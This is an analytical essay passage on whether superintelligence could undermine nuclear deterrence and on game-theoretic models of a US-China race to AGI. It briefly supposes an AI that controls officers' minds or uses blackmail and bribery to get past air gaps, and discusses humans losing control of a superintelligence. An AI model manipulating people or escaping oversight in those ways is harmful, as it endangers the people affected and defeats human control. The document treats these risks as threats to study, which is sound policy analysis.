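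Complexity matters most for a disarming strike, which would involve thousands of uncertain steps. Sensors, missiles, software and people would all have to work, nearly at once, against an enemy trying to mislead them. The attacker could not rehearse on the real target. An AI's simulations would rest on guesses about what the enemy had hidden, and Fearon doubts that leaders could tell whether its forecast was better than an ordinary one or badly misleading. Hacking would also be hard to rehearse, because testing malware on a rival's nuclear network could look like the start of a war.

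The defender, meanwhile, has many ways to respond, and most of them do not require equally good AI:

- It can build decoys, which make the attacker's search harder and are often much cheaper than real weapons.
- It can strengthen its air gaps, which means keeping nuclear computers physically disconnected from outside networks. Crews can program a missile's target before launch, so that it needs no later signal that an enemy could forge.
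- It can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans, owes something to Russian worries about American missile defence.
- It can place weapons in advance on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the enemy's country. Smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and Fearon sees no reason to assume that small nuclear devices would be easier to catch.
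- If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Fearon allows one large exception, for an AI that could control the minds of officers or leaders. He does not know what would stop it, though he adds that nuclear weapons might then be a minor worry. An AI that was merely very good at blackmail or bribery could also get past some air gaps, because these depend on the people who maintain the equipment. But it would have to corrupt enough people, in several separate services, without any of them reporting it.

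Some of the remedies are alarming. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could fall into the wrong hands or explode by accident, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to deter. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence may be dangerous as well as costly, but he argues that a determined nuclear power could keep its ability to retaliate.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker destroys each launcher with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is that probability raised to the 100th power.

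| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99% |

An attack with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would be extremely reliable by military standards, but against 100 launchers it would probably leave at least one missile. If each strike succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent. With 200 launchers, it falls to 13 per cent.

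Missile defence can make up for some misses. If it stops nine out of ten surviving missiles, each launcher has only a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a missile through (0.01 × 0.1), and the chance that no missile arrives rises from 37 to 90 per cent. A missed submarine is harder to make up for, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. A defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would let two through on average and have only a 13 per cent chance of stopping all 200.

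These figures assume that launchers survive or are destroyed independently, which is unrealistic because the launchers share methods of hiding and the attacker's weapons share sensors and software. In the extreme case, each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of destruction, but all 100 survive or are destroyed together. The chance of destroying them all rises to 99 per cent. The average number of survivors is still one, but in the 1 per cent of cases where the strike fails, the attacker faces the whole force.

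Shared causes of failure also limit the benefit of better weapons. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has fooled the entire tracking system, and that otherwise the strike destroys each launcher with probability 0.999 and all of them with probability of about 0.90. The chance of complete success is then 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent, and even perfect weapons could raise it only to 95 per cent.

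An attacker would struggle to learn how often launchers would escape. It would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a launcher escapes less than once in 1,000 attempts. Trials against its own dummy launchers at home would not test any trick that the enemy was saving for wartime.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker must destroy every weapon. Theorists of mutual assured destruction generally think that a few surviving weapons deter almost as well as many. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long influenced American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the independent case, with a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher, there is a 98 per cent chance that no more than three survive. A leader willing to lose three cities might be tempted to attack if he trusted that estimate. There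 is some reason to think leaders are more cautious, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons.

### Geist on combining sensor data

The hope that computers could find a hidden nuclear force is older than modern AI. Geist and Lohn describe an American project from the late 1980s that used expert systems, programs built from human-written rules, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers. They also report that specialists at a 2017 RAND workshop disagreed about whether AI could track and target a retaliatory force. One group, mostly nuclear experts, thought it could. A second group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought that machine-learning systems were inherently easy to deceive and that defenders would exploit this.

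Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) is a book-length development of the sceptical view. Lin's review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains that the book's argument has two independent parts, the first of which concerns unreliable information. Sensors break and enemies plant false evidence, so an analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore. More reports cannot supply that theory, because they may be false too.

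The second part comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many different arrangements of real launchers and decoys can fit the same sensor readings, and an attacker has to identify the right one before the launchers move. If 40 sightings could each be real or false, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, and each further uncertain sighting doubles the number. Good algorithms can often avoid checking every combination, but Geist argues that the hardest cases would take any computer far too long.

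Lin, who admires the book, notes two ways around this obstacle. The proof of difficulty applies to the worst cases, and real battlefields may usually be easier. A computer can also look for an approximate answer, which often takes much less work. Both points are stronger for ordinary warfare than for a disarming strike. A general can win a battle with a map that misses one truck in 50, but in a disarming strike the missed truck may carry a nuclear missile. The defender will also try to create the hard cases. It knows its own launchers and can use AI to test which disguises work, while the attacker has to guess. An approximate map might still be good enough for a leader who wanted only to limit the damage.

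### Command links and the cryptographic findings of 2026

Submarines and trucks have to receive orders by radio or some other signal, so air gaps cannot protect the whole system. Fearon suggests strong encryption and printed tables of random codes, which both sender and receiver would hold in advance.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The main result is a much faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the main American standards, but expected it to improve. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that there are also separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography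 now in use. American officials urged a faster switch to newer methods but saw no immediate and widespread threat.

These findings do not show that anyone can read or forge a launch order. The lattice result concerns public-key methods, which let two parties establish a secret over an open channel, and running the attack would take a quantum computer. A navy can instead give its captains secret codes before they sail. If those codes are truly random, at least as long as the messages, and used only once, no amount of computing can recover an encrypted message. The findings give governments a reason to check which command links depend on public-key methods. The unpublished discoveries may matter more because they affect systems already in service. Better codes would not prevent jamming, theft of code tables or flaws in the receiver's software.

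### Whether defenders could respond in time

Fearon's countermeasures take money and time, and the more serious recent objections focus on those two constraints. Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been impossible mainly because they cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country relying on interceptors runs out of money first. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold or more by the mid-2030s, and gives the example of a $100,000 interceptor against a missile that still costs $1 million.

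That challenges the usual assumption that defenders can always add more weapons, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions behind the numbers. If each missile carried nine decoys that looked just like its warhead, the other side would need ten interceptors, which would again cost $1 million. Pimpale's evidence comes partly from two American rocket companies, where production accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending and research and administration for the rest. Even if AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only twofold to threefold. A tenfold cut would require much cheaper production and parts as well. The leader's rivals would also have to miss out on most of the savings, which is unlikely if their AI is only a few months behind.

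The speed of technological progress may be the greater danger. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American missile submarine, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class is supposed to serve until late in the century. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, producing a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of the twelve submarines first deployed, the science of detecting it would be 50 years ahead of what its designers had expected at the end of its life.

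The example shows how a force could become obsolete before it was finished, although it assumes that faster science quickly produces working sensors. An ocean-wide network would need enormous numbers of satellites and drones, and a rival would see them being deployed. The rival could respond with cheap measures such as netting, decoys and noise-makers long before it had a new submarine. Winter-Levy is more worried about a breakthrough in analysing data that a country already collects, because rivals might not notice it and so might not know to move their launchers.

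If a state secretly gained the ability to find a rival's nuclear weapons, it would have to reveal that ability in order to coerce the rival, which would then change how it hid its weapons. The ability is therefore most useful for a surprise attack, which also requires the most confidence in an untested system.

### Why a weak nuclear state can resist a strong one

If second-strike forces survive, a lead in AI gives a country less power than it would have before 1945. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. If one government will accept a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe to get its way and the other will accept 20 per cent, the second can win even with a weaker army.

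North Korea is his main example. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny by comparison. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, because Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons programme. A country whose economy AI had made ten times larger would face the same problem.

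This protection has limits. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a leader in superintelligence might still dominate most of the others, unless a nuclear ally was willing to take risks to protect them. Fearon also thinks that better targeting and hacking could help a state seize territory that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. It would shift power seriously, but the leader could not safely invade China, Russia or the United States.

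### Threats that are hard to imagine, and mistaken beliefs

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence because nobody can define what it would do. A threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People before modern medicine could not have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare became a danger. They suggest that humans speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

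The objection is fair against anyone who treats Fearon's list of defences as complete, but it does not make a successful strike likely or refute his more specific points. A superintelligence would still lack information that nobody had recorded, and a leader would still have to risk the country on an untried plan. Fearon's case is strong against the methods that Aschenbrenner and others have described. It applies much less to methods that no one has thought of, so even a small chance of a very fast takeoff deserves attention from people who plan nuclear forces.

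Gubrud's point that leaders act on false beliefs applies here. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that a tracking system can be destabilising if it only seems capable, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. A government that thinks its missiles will soon be vulnerable may build more of them or prepare to launch as soon as its radars report an attack. It may also give junior commanders authority to fire in case the capital is destroyed. Each step makes a disarming strike harder but also makes it easier for a false alarm or a single officer's mistake to start a nuclear war.

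## Why states are expected to race for superintelligence

Governments that believe being first brings dominance have a strong reason to race for superintelligence, especially if they think their rivals believe it too. Zoltan Istvan put this argument in simple terms in 2015 but left out the chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone. Game theorists have taken that chance into account, and several conclude that well-informed states would do better to hold back.

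### Istvan's AI Imperative

Istvan published the AI Imperative in March 2015, while he was running for president of the United States, in an article for the technology magazine Motherboard called *A Global Arms Race to Create a Superintelligent AI is Looming*. It has three premises:

1. Experts think superintelligent AI is probably possible, and with enough resources somebody could build it soon, perhaps in 10 to 20 years.
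2. If people can control it, whoever launches it first will probably have the strongest one indefinitely, because they can program it to undermine or control every other AI.
3. The government that launches and controls it first will almost certainly end up leading the most powerful nation in the world.

Any of the argument's premises could be false, although Istvan called it tautological. The time limit in the first premise runs from 2025 to 2035, so it has not yet expired. The second premise distinguishes AI from the atomic bomb. Istvan asked readers to imagine being the first to build the bomb and also deciding who else could ever have one. The third premise requires the leader to overcome rivals that already have nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks very difficult.

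Istvan then considered four courses the world could take. The first was to ban the technology, as the world has banned chemical weapons, but he thought the benefits were too attractive and that someone would build it anyway, openly or in secret. The second was to develop it through an international consortium, but he took the spread of nuclear weapons as a sign that great powers do not share what protects their own people. The third was for all nations to unite under one elected government and build the machine together. He liked this option best in principle and thought it might be inevitable in the long run, but it would take far longer than 10 or 20 years. That left the fourth, a national race, which he expected America to enter whichever party was in power. He wanted America to win and keep the machine for itself, while sharing the non-military benefits.

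Istvan argues by elimination, so his argument is only as strong as his reasons for rejecting the other courses. The comparison with chemical weapons partly weakens his case, since nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans them and the declared stockpiles are gone, although some governments have cheated. But a strong army loses little by giving up poison gas, while a government that believed Istvan's second premise would think that giving up superintelligence meant giving up control of the world.

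He also guessed that the American military would spend trillions of dollars within ten years on an AI project many times larger than the Manhattan Project. Instead, private companies built the leading systems, mostly with investors' money. More seriously, he assumes in passing that the builders will control the machine, so he never considers a race that nobody wins.

### The Singularity Disparity and Istvan's change of mind

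Readers' comments on the article led Istvan to ask what would happen if one nation also controlled the technology for merging people with the machine. In his view, people can reach the Singularity only if someone builds a superintelligence and finds a way to join human minds to it. A country that owned both could decide who reached the Singularity. It might allow only its own citizens, the very rich or high party officials to do so.

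From this he drew a second principle, the "Singularity Disparity", which holds that the first person or group to go through the Singularity will do whatever it takes to limit the power and intelligence that others can gain in the same way, to guarantee its own power and existence. Together with the AI Imperative, this principle implies that a state would want to be first and would then hold everyone else back.

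Istvan weakened this idea in the same article by suggesting that there could be many Singularities, and that people who had gone through one might care little about what was left on Earth. They would then have less reason to keep others down. But a rival government could hardly count on that, because it would be relying on the goodwill of people it could neither understand nor resist.

Istvan has since become much more afraid of AI itself. Early in 2026, as a Democratic candidate for governor of California, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*, that there was at least a 50 per cent chance that AI would kill most people, probably within a decade. He attributed the change to studying AI ethics at Oxford. He said he would consider every way of stopping superintelligence, at least for now, and he supported a treaty that would let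 governments halt development. In BeInCrypto's *California Governor Candidate Warns about AI's Critical Threat to Humanity*, he proposed that the United States, China and Russia agree on guardrails, though he thought this unlikely.

He still supports the race, though, and told Shapira that America needs to beat China in AI and that if Americans stop, China will create it first. He reconciles these views by supporting AI in general but opposing superintelligence. The two are hard to separate in practice, because the country that leads in ordinary AI research will also be closest to superintelligence. He again expects a world government, and now thinks it will almost certainly not come about peacefully. He speculated that the United States might start a third world war to control its competitors in AI, but he offered no evidence for this and did not endorse it.

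### Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead

In 2015 Istvan assumed that people could control the machine. In the 2024 essay that argued AI could disarm a nuclear power, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the difficulty of control as a reason to race. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a healthy lead. If necessary, the leading laboratory could then give up part of that lead to slow down during the intelligence explosion and work on alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend. He argued that if several countries were level, none could risk slowing down, and that a lead would also let Washington oversee an international safety regime.

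Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of this plan. The plan assumes that China would not start a war to prevent American superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it and overthrow its government, without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule permanent, but an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. And a lead helps safety only if the leading government cares about safety. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern for alignment.

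The leading country also cannot know in advance how long alignment will take. A three-month lead, for example, would be too short if alignment took four months. Racing may lengthen the lead but bring superintelligence sooner, and a country that gained two months on its rival by finishing a year earlier would leave the world with less time overall to work on alignment. Aschenbrenner's plan makes more sense if alignment research done in the last few months, with help from very capable AI, is worth more than years of earlier work. That may be true, but it means leaving the hardest part of the problem until the race is most intense.

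### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition reduces safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

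A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* sets how much skill matters. If *μ* is 5, the best team can be almost five points ahead of the worst, while a team that abandons all its precautions gains only one point. If *μ* is 0.2, skimping on precautions nearly always decides the winner.

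The three researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to a team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It loses *ε*/*n* from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

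For *μ* = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always increases the risk of disaster, and more teams usually do. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also increases it, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team's capability is known to all, the best team needs only enough of a lead to discourage the second-best, so its safety level equals the gap in capability between them divided by the level of enmity. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the winner accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

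However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. With *μ* = 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

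The result about knowledge counts against the hope that openness will calm a race. OpenAI's loss record, for example, showed competitors how far they had to go, and treaty inspectors might also learn how advanced a rival's AI was. But a government can know that its rival is keeping a promise without knowing how capable it is, and the model doesn't include promises, because every team has to compete. The model is therefore more useful for studying how careless a race might become than whether states would enter one.

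### A game between two states

A simple game with invented numbers adds the option of holding back. Two equal states each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 10 and losing 0, and if both hold back, each gets 6. If either or both race, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe worth −20 to each. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

A state that races alone expects a payoff of 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. That is more than 6 only if *p* is below 4/30, about 13 per cent. If both race, each expects 5 − 25*p*. A state that holds back while the other races either loses the race or shares in the catastrophe, so it expects −20*p*.

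| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Both hold back | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 3.75 | −1 | 6 | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 7 | 2.5 | −2 | 6 | No confidence is enough |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | −4 | 6 | 67% |
| 30% | 1 | −2.5 | −6 | 6 | 41% |

When the risk is below 13 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had held back. Above 13 per cent, a state that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, so an agreement can hold without punishments. But mutual racing is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. The outcome then depends on how much each state trusts the other to hold back. At a 20 per cent risk, a state should hold back only if it is at least 67 per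 cent sure that its rival will.

That figure depends on how bad it is to lose. If coming second were worth 4 instead of 0, the state would need to be only 55 per cent sure. A smaller prize also favours restraint. If winning were worth 8, racing alone would be better than restraint only if the risk were below about 7 per cent. Evidence that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence therefore matters even to a government that still expects some advantage from being first.

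The two states may also disagree about the risk, in which case the more confident one draws the other into the race. If one thinks the risk is 5 per cent and the other thinks it is 20, the first will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, will race as well. The second would do better to stay out only if joining added a lot of risk. For example, if one racer alone brought a 20 per cent risk, joining would have to raise it above 36 per cent.

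### RAND's models

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have built more general versions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to safety. One of them is certain to build it. The first receives *A* and the second *B*, and both incur a shared loss *c* if either accelerated. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is less than half.

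Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from ½ to 1 − *x*, for an expected gain of (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is more than the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, both mutual caution and mutual acceleration are stable. With *A* = 10, *B* = 0 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 3, so the game changes when *c* passes 3. Two cautious countries each expect only 5, because they are still competing, compared with 6 from joint restraint in the two-state game above. In either game, a country that believes its rival will accelerate should accelerate too, because it will bear the shared cost anyway.

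Their second version has many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. Suppose that AGI arrives in each round with probability *q*, and that each country commits to one pace until then. Mutual caution is stable if its return per round exceeds the return from accelerating alone by at least *q*/(1 − *q*) times the difference between the gain from accelerating and the shared cost, *c*. If the gain is 3 and *c* is 1, caution has to return 0.22 more per round when *q* is 10 per cent, but 2 more when *q* is 50 per cent. So as long as the gain is greater than the shared cost, mutual caution gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer.

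Countries that can respond to each other can also cooperate by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. This can work if both value the long run and prefer the returns from mutual caution to those from mutual acceleration, but each has to be able to detect when the other cheats. That is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

Root (2026), also writing for RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's first game, cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and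 the spread of AGI to others. The two models probably differ on repetition because they let countries do different things between rounds. Abraham and colleagues let countries only speed up, so a cautious rival can still respond later. If one round of sabotage or attack can cripple a country, the threat of future punishment deters much less.

### A moratorium from self-interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. Critics replied that any country that stopped would give its rivals the advantage. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when stopping would serve a state's own interests.

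Their model has two states, each of which races or pauses. A win by a racing state carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while a win by a pausing state carries none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. This can make a catastrophe far worse than a hated rival's victory, which the model by Armstrong and colleagues did not allow.

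A further quantity, *σ*, represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is low, small differences in effort nearly settle the result. When it is high, racing improves a state's odds by less. For two states of equal ability, the formulas give these values of *C*:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
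|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above the second, both pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between the two is Trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to. In the two-state game, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good, which corresponds to *C* = 2. In the first row, this value falls just inside Trust, as does a 15 per cent risk in the two-state game.

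Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose that *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause, even if the laggard races, once *C* is above 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches 3.6. By pausing, the leader lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 6 per cent, but raises its own chance of losing from 12 per cent to 38 per cent. Aschenbrenner hoped that a leader would accept this kind of trade.

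The model may understate the risk of pausing. In it, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence, and any superintelligence it builds is perfectly safe. A real moratorium might end with the alignment problem unsolved.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to the more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park the same year, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. These are signs of concern, but the institutes do not stop anybody from building superintelligence, and the outcome in the model depends on how much the leaders of both states fear a catastrophe. Donald Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is much closer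 to Istvan's third premise.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. They argue that a country would still have to get past three dangers to win the race.

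The first risk is war with a rival that sees the project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman think a country could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals believed they could win the race. But governments that did not understand superintelligence would not be racing, and a project that size would be very hard to hide. Rivals would believe they could win only if the race was close, and then victory would be far from certain.

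Aschenbrenner's plan faces a serious difficulty. A lead large enough to give the leader time for safety work is also large enough to frighten a rival into attacking. If the race is close enough to reassure the rival, the leader has no time to spare for that work. The leader could avoid this problem if its rivals misjudged how far ahead it was or thought an attack was certain to fail.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest. Their point about military power is more about how large the disaster would be than how likely it is, but size alone can change a government's choice. If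 the catastrophe in the two-state game were worth −100 instead of −20, racing alone would beat restraint only when the risk was below 3.6 per cent.

The third danger is that the project succeeds and destroys the political system it was meant to protect. The people who controlled the machine would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, and the race would push them to build it quickly and in secret, without public debate. This is a strong reason for citizens of a democracy to oppose a race, but it may not deter the leaders who decide whether to race, since some would expect to hold that power themselves.

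Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it thinks others will. They believe inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. That is the weakest step in their case, because the companies closest to superintelligence in 2026 are developing it from commercial products, with the same staff and chips. Inspectors could still count large data centres, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

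The argument as a whole is conditional, since the trap catches only those who accept Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence could do.

### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to reach superintelligence first is dangerous even though nobody knows when it would arrive or whether it would be powerful enough to be decisive. At most one side can win, and the United States might be overtaken. A race makes war more likely by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions and by making the balance of power uncertain. It also increases the chance that humans lose control of AI altogether, a risk that earlier arms races did not pose.

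They say most about the third risk. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race shortens the time left for alignment research, diverts money from it and makes countries more secretive, which hinders public debate and joint work with rivals. Careful developers may disagree about what is safe, and then the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Officials might also knowingly accept a high risk. They quote Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the danger of nuclear war.

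The first risk, losing the race, supports Rendall and colleagues' conclusion less than the other two do. A country that may lose could take that as a reason to try harder, as Istvan and Aschenbrenner both did. It is a reason for restraint only if the country would also gain something from nobody winning. Rendall and colleagues' other two risks meet that condition, because a war or an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the leading country as well as those behind it. They add that talk of a race could cause one, because they do not think China is clearly racing but it might feel compelled to start.

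Of the remedies they discuss, they are most hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if treaties fail. Such research would make it more likely that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to align it. The two-state game suggests that its effect would depend on what the states would have done without it. If they were going to race anyway, research that cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10 would raise each side's expected result from 0 to 2.5. If they had been holding back because they trusted each other, the same research would make racing alone worth 7, compared with 6 for restraint, and the states would need inspections and penalties to keep their agreement.

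## Whether a race is under way, and whether arms races lead to war

The race models assume two states that both want superintelligence, which only partly describes the United States and China. American companies are racing one another to AGI with their government's encouragement, while the Chinese government has put most of its effort into spreading useful AI through the economy. Before 1945, great powers that were both arming quickly went to war more often, but the arms races may not have caused the wars, since hostility between the powers could explain both.

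### American policy, money and chips

American officials openly describe a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and says it is imperative that the United States and its allies win. Joe Biden's administration held similar views. Its 2022 controls on exports of advanced chips to China came partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

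Most AI spending is private. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, which they hope to earn back from customers. That is about 360 times the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024. The largest Chinese commitments are smaller. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a promise by the state-owned Bank of China of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, or about $28 billion a year.

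Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. A government that expected the loser of the race to be at the winner's mercy would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to win. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world that ran on American technology instead of China's, and selling chips abroad can serve that aim. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

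Policy tightened again in November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The new rules also cover remote access, which had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The H200 stayed on sale under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

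AI development is also much less secret than the nuclear arms race was. OpenAI published its loss record, and Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models, which no government did with bomb designs. China has reportedly told its leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States, so secrecy may be growing. The United States is trying to stay ahead in AI, but it has not put the work under military control or cut China off completely.

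### What China wants

China's best-known official plans barely mention AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national blueprint, aims to apply AI across industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI but does not commit the country to one. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power into a single project, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

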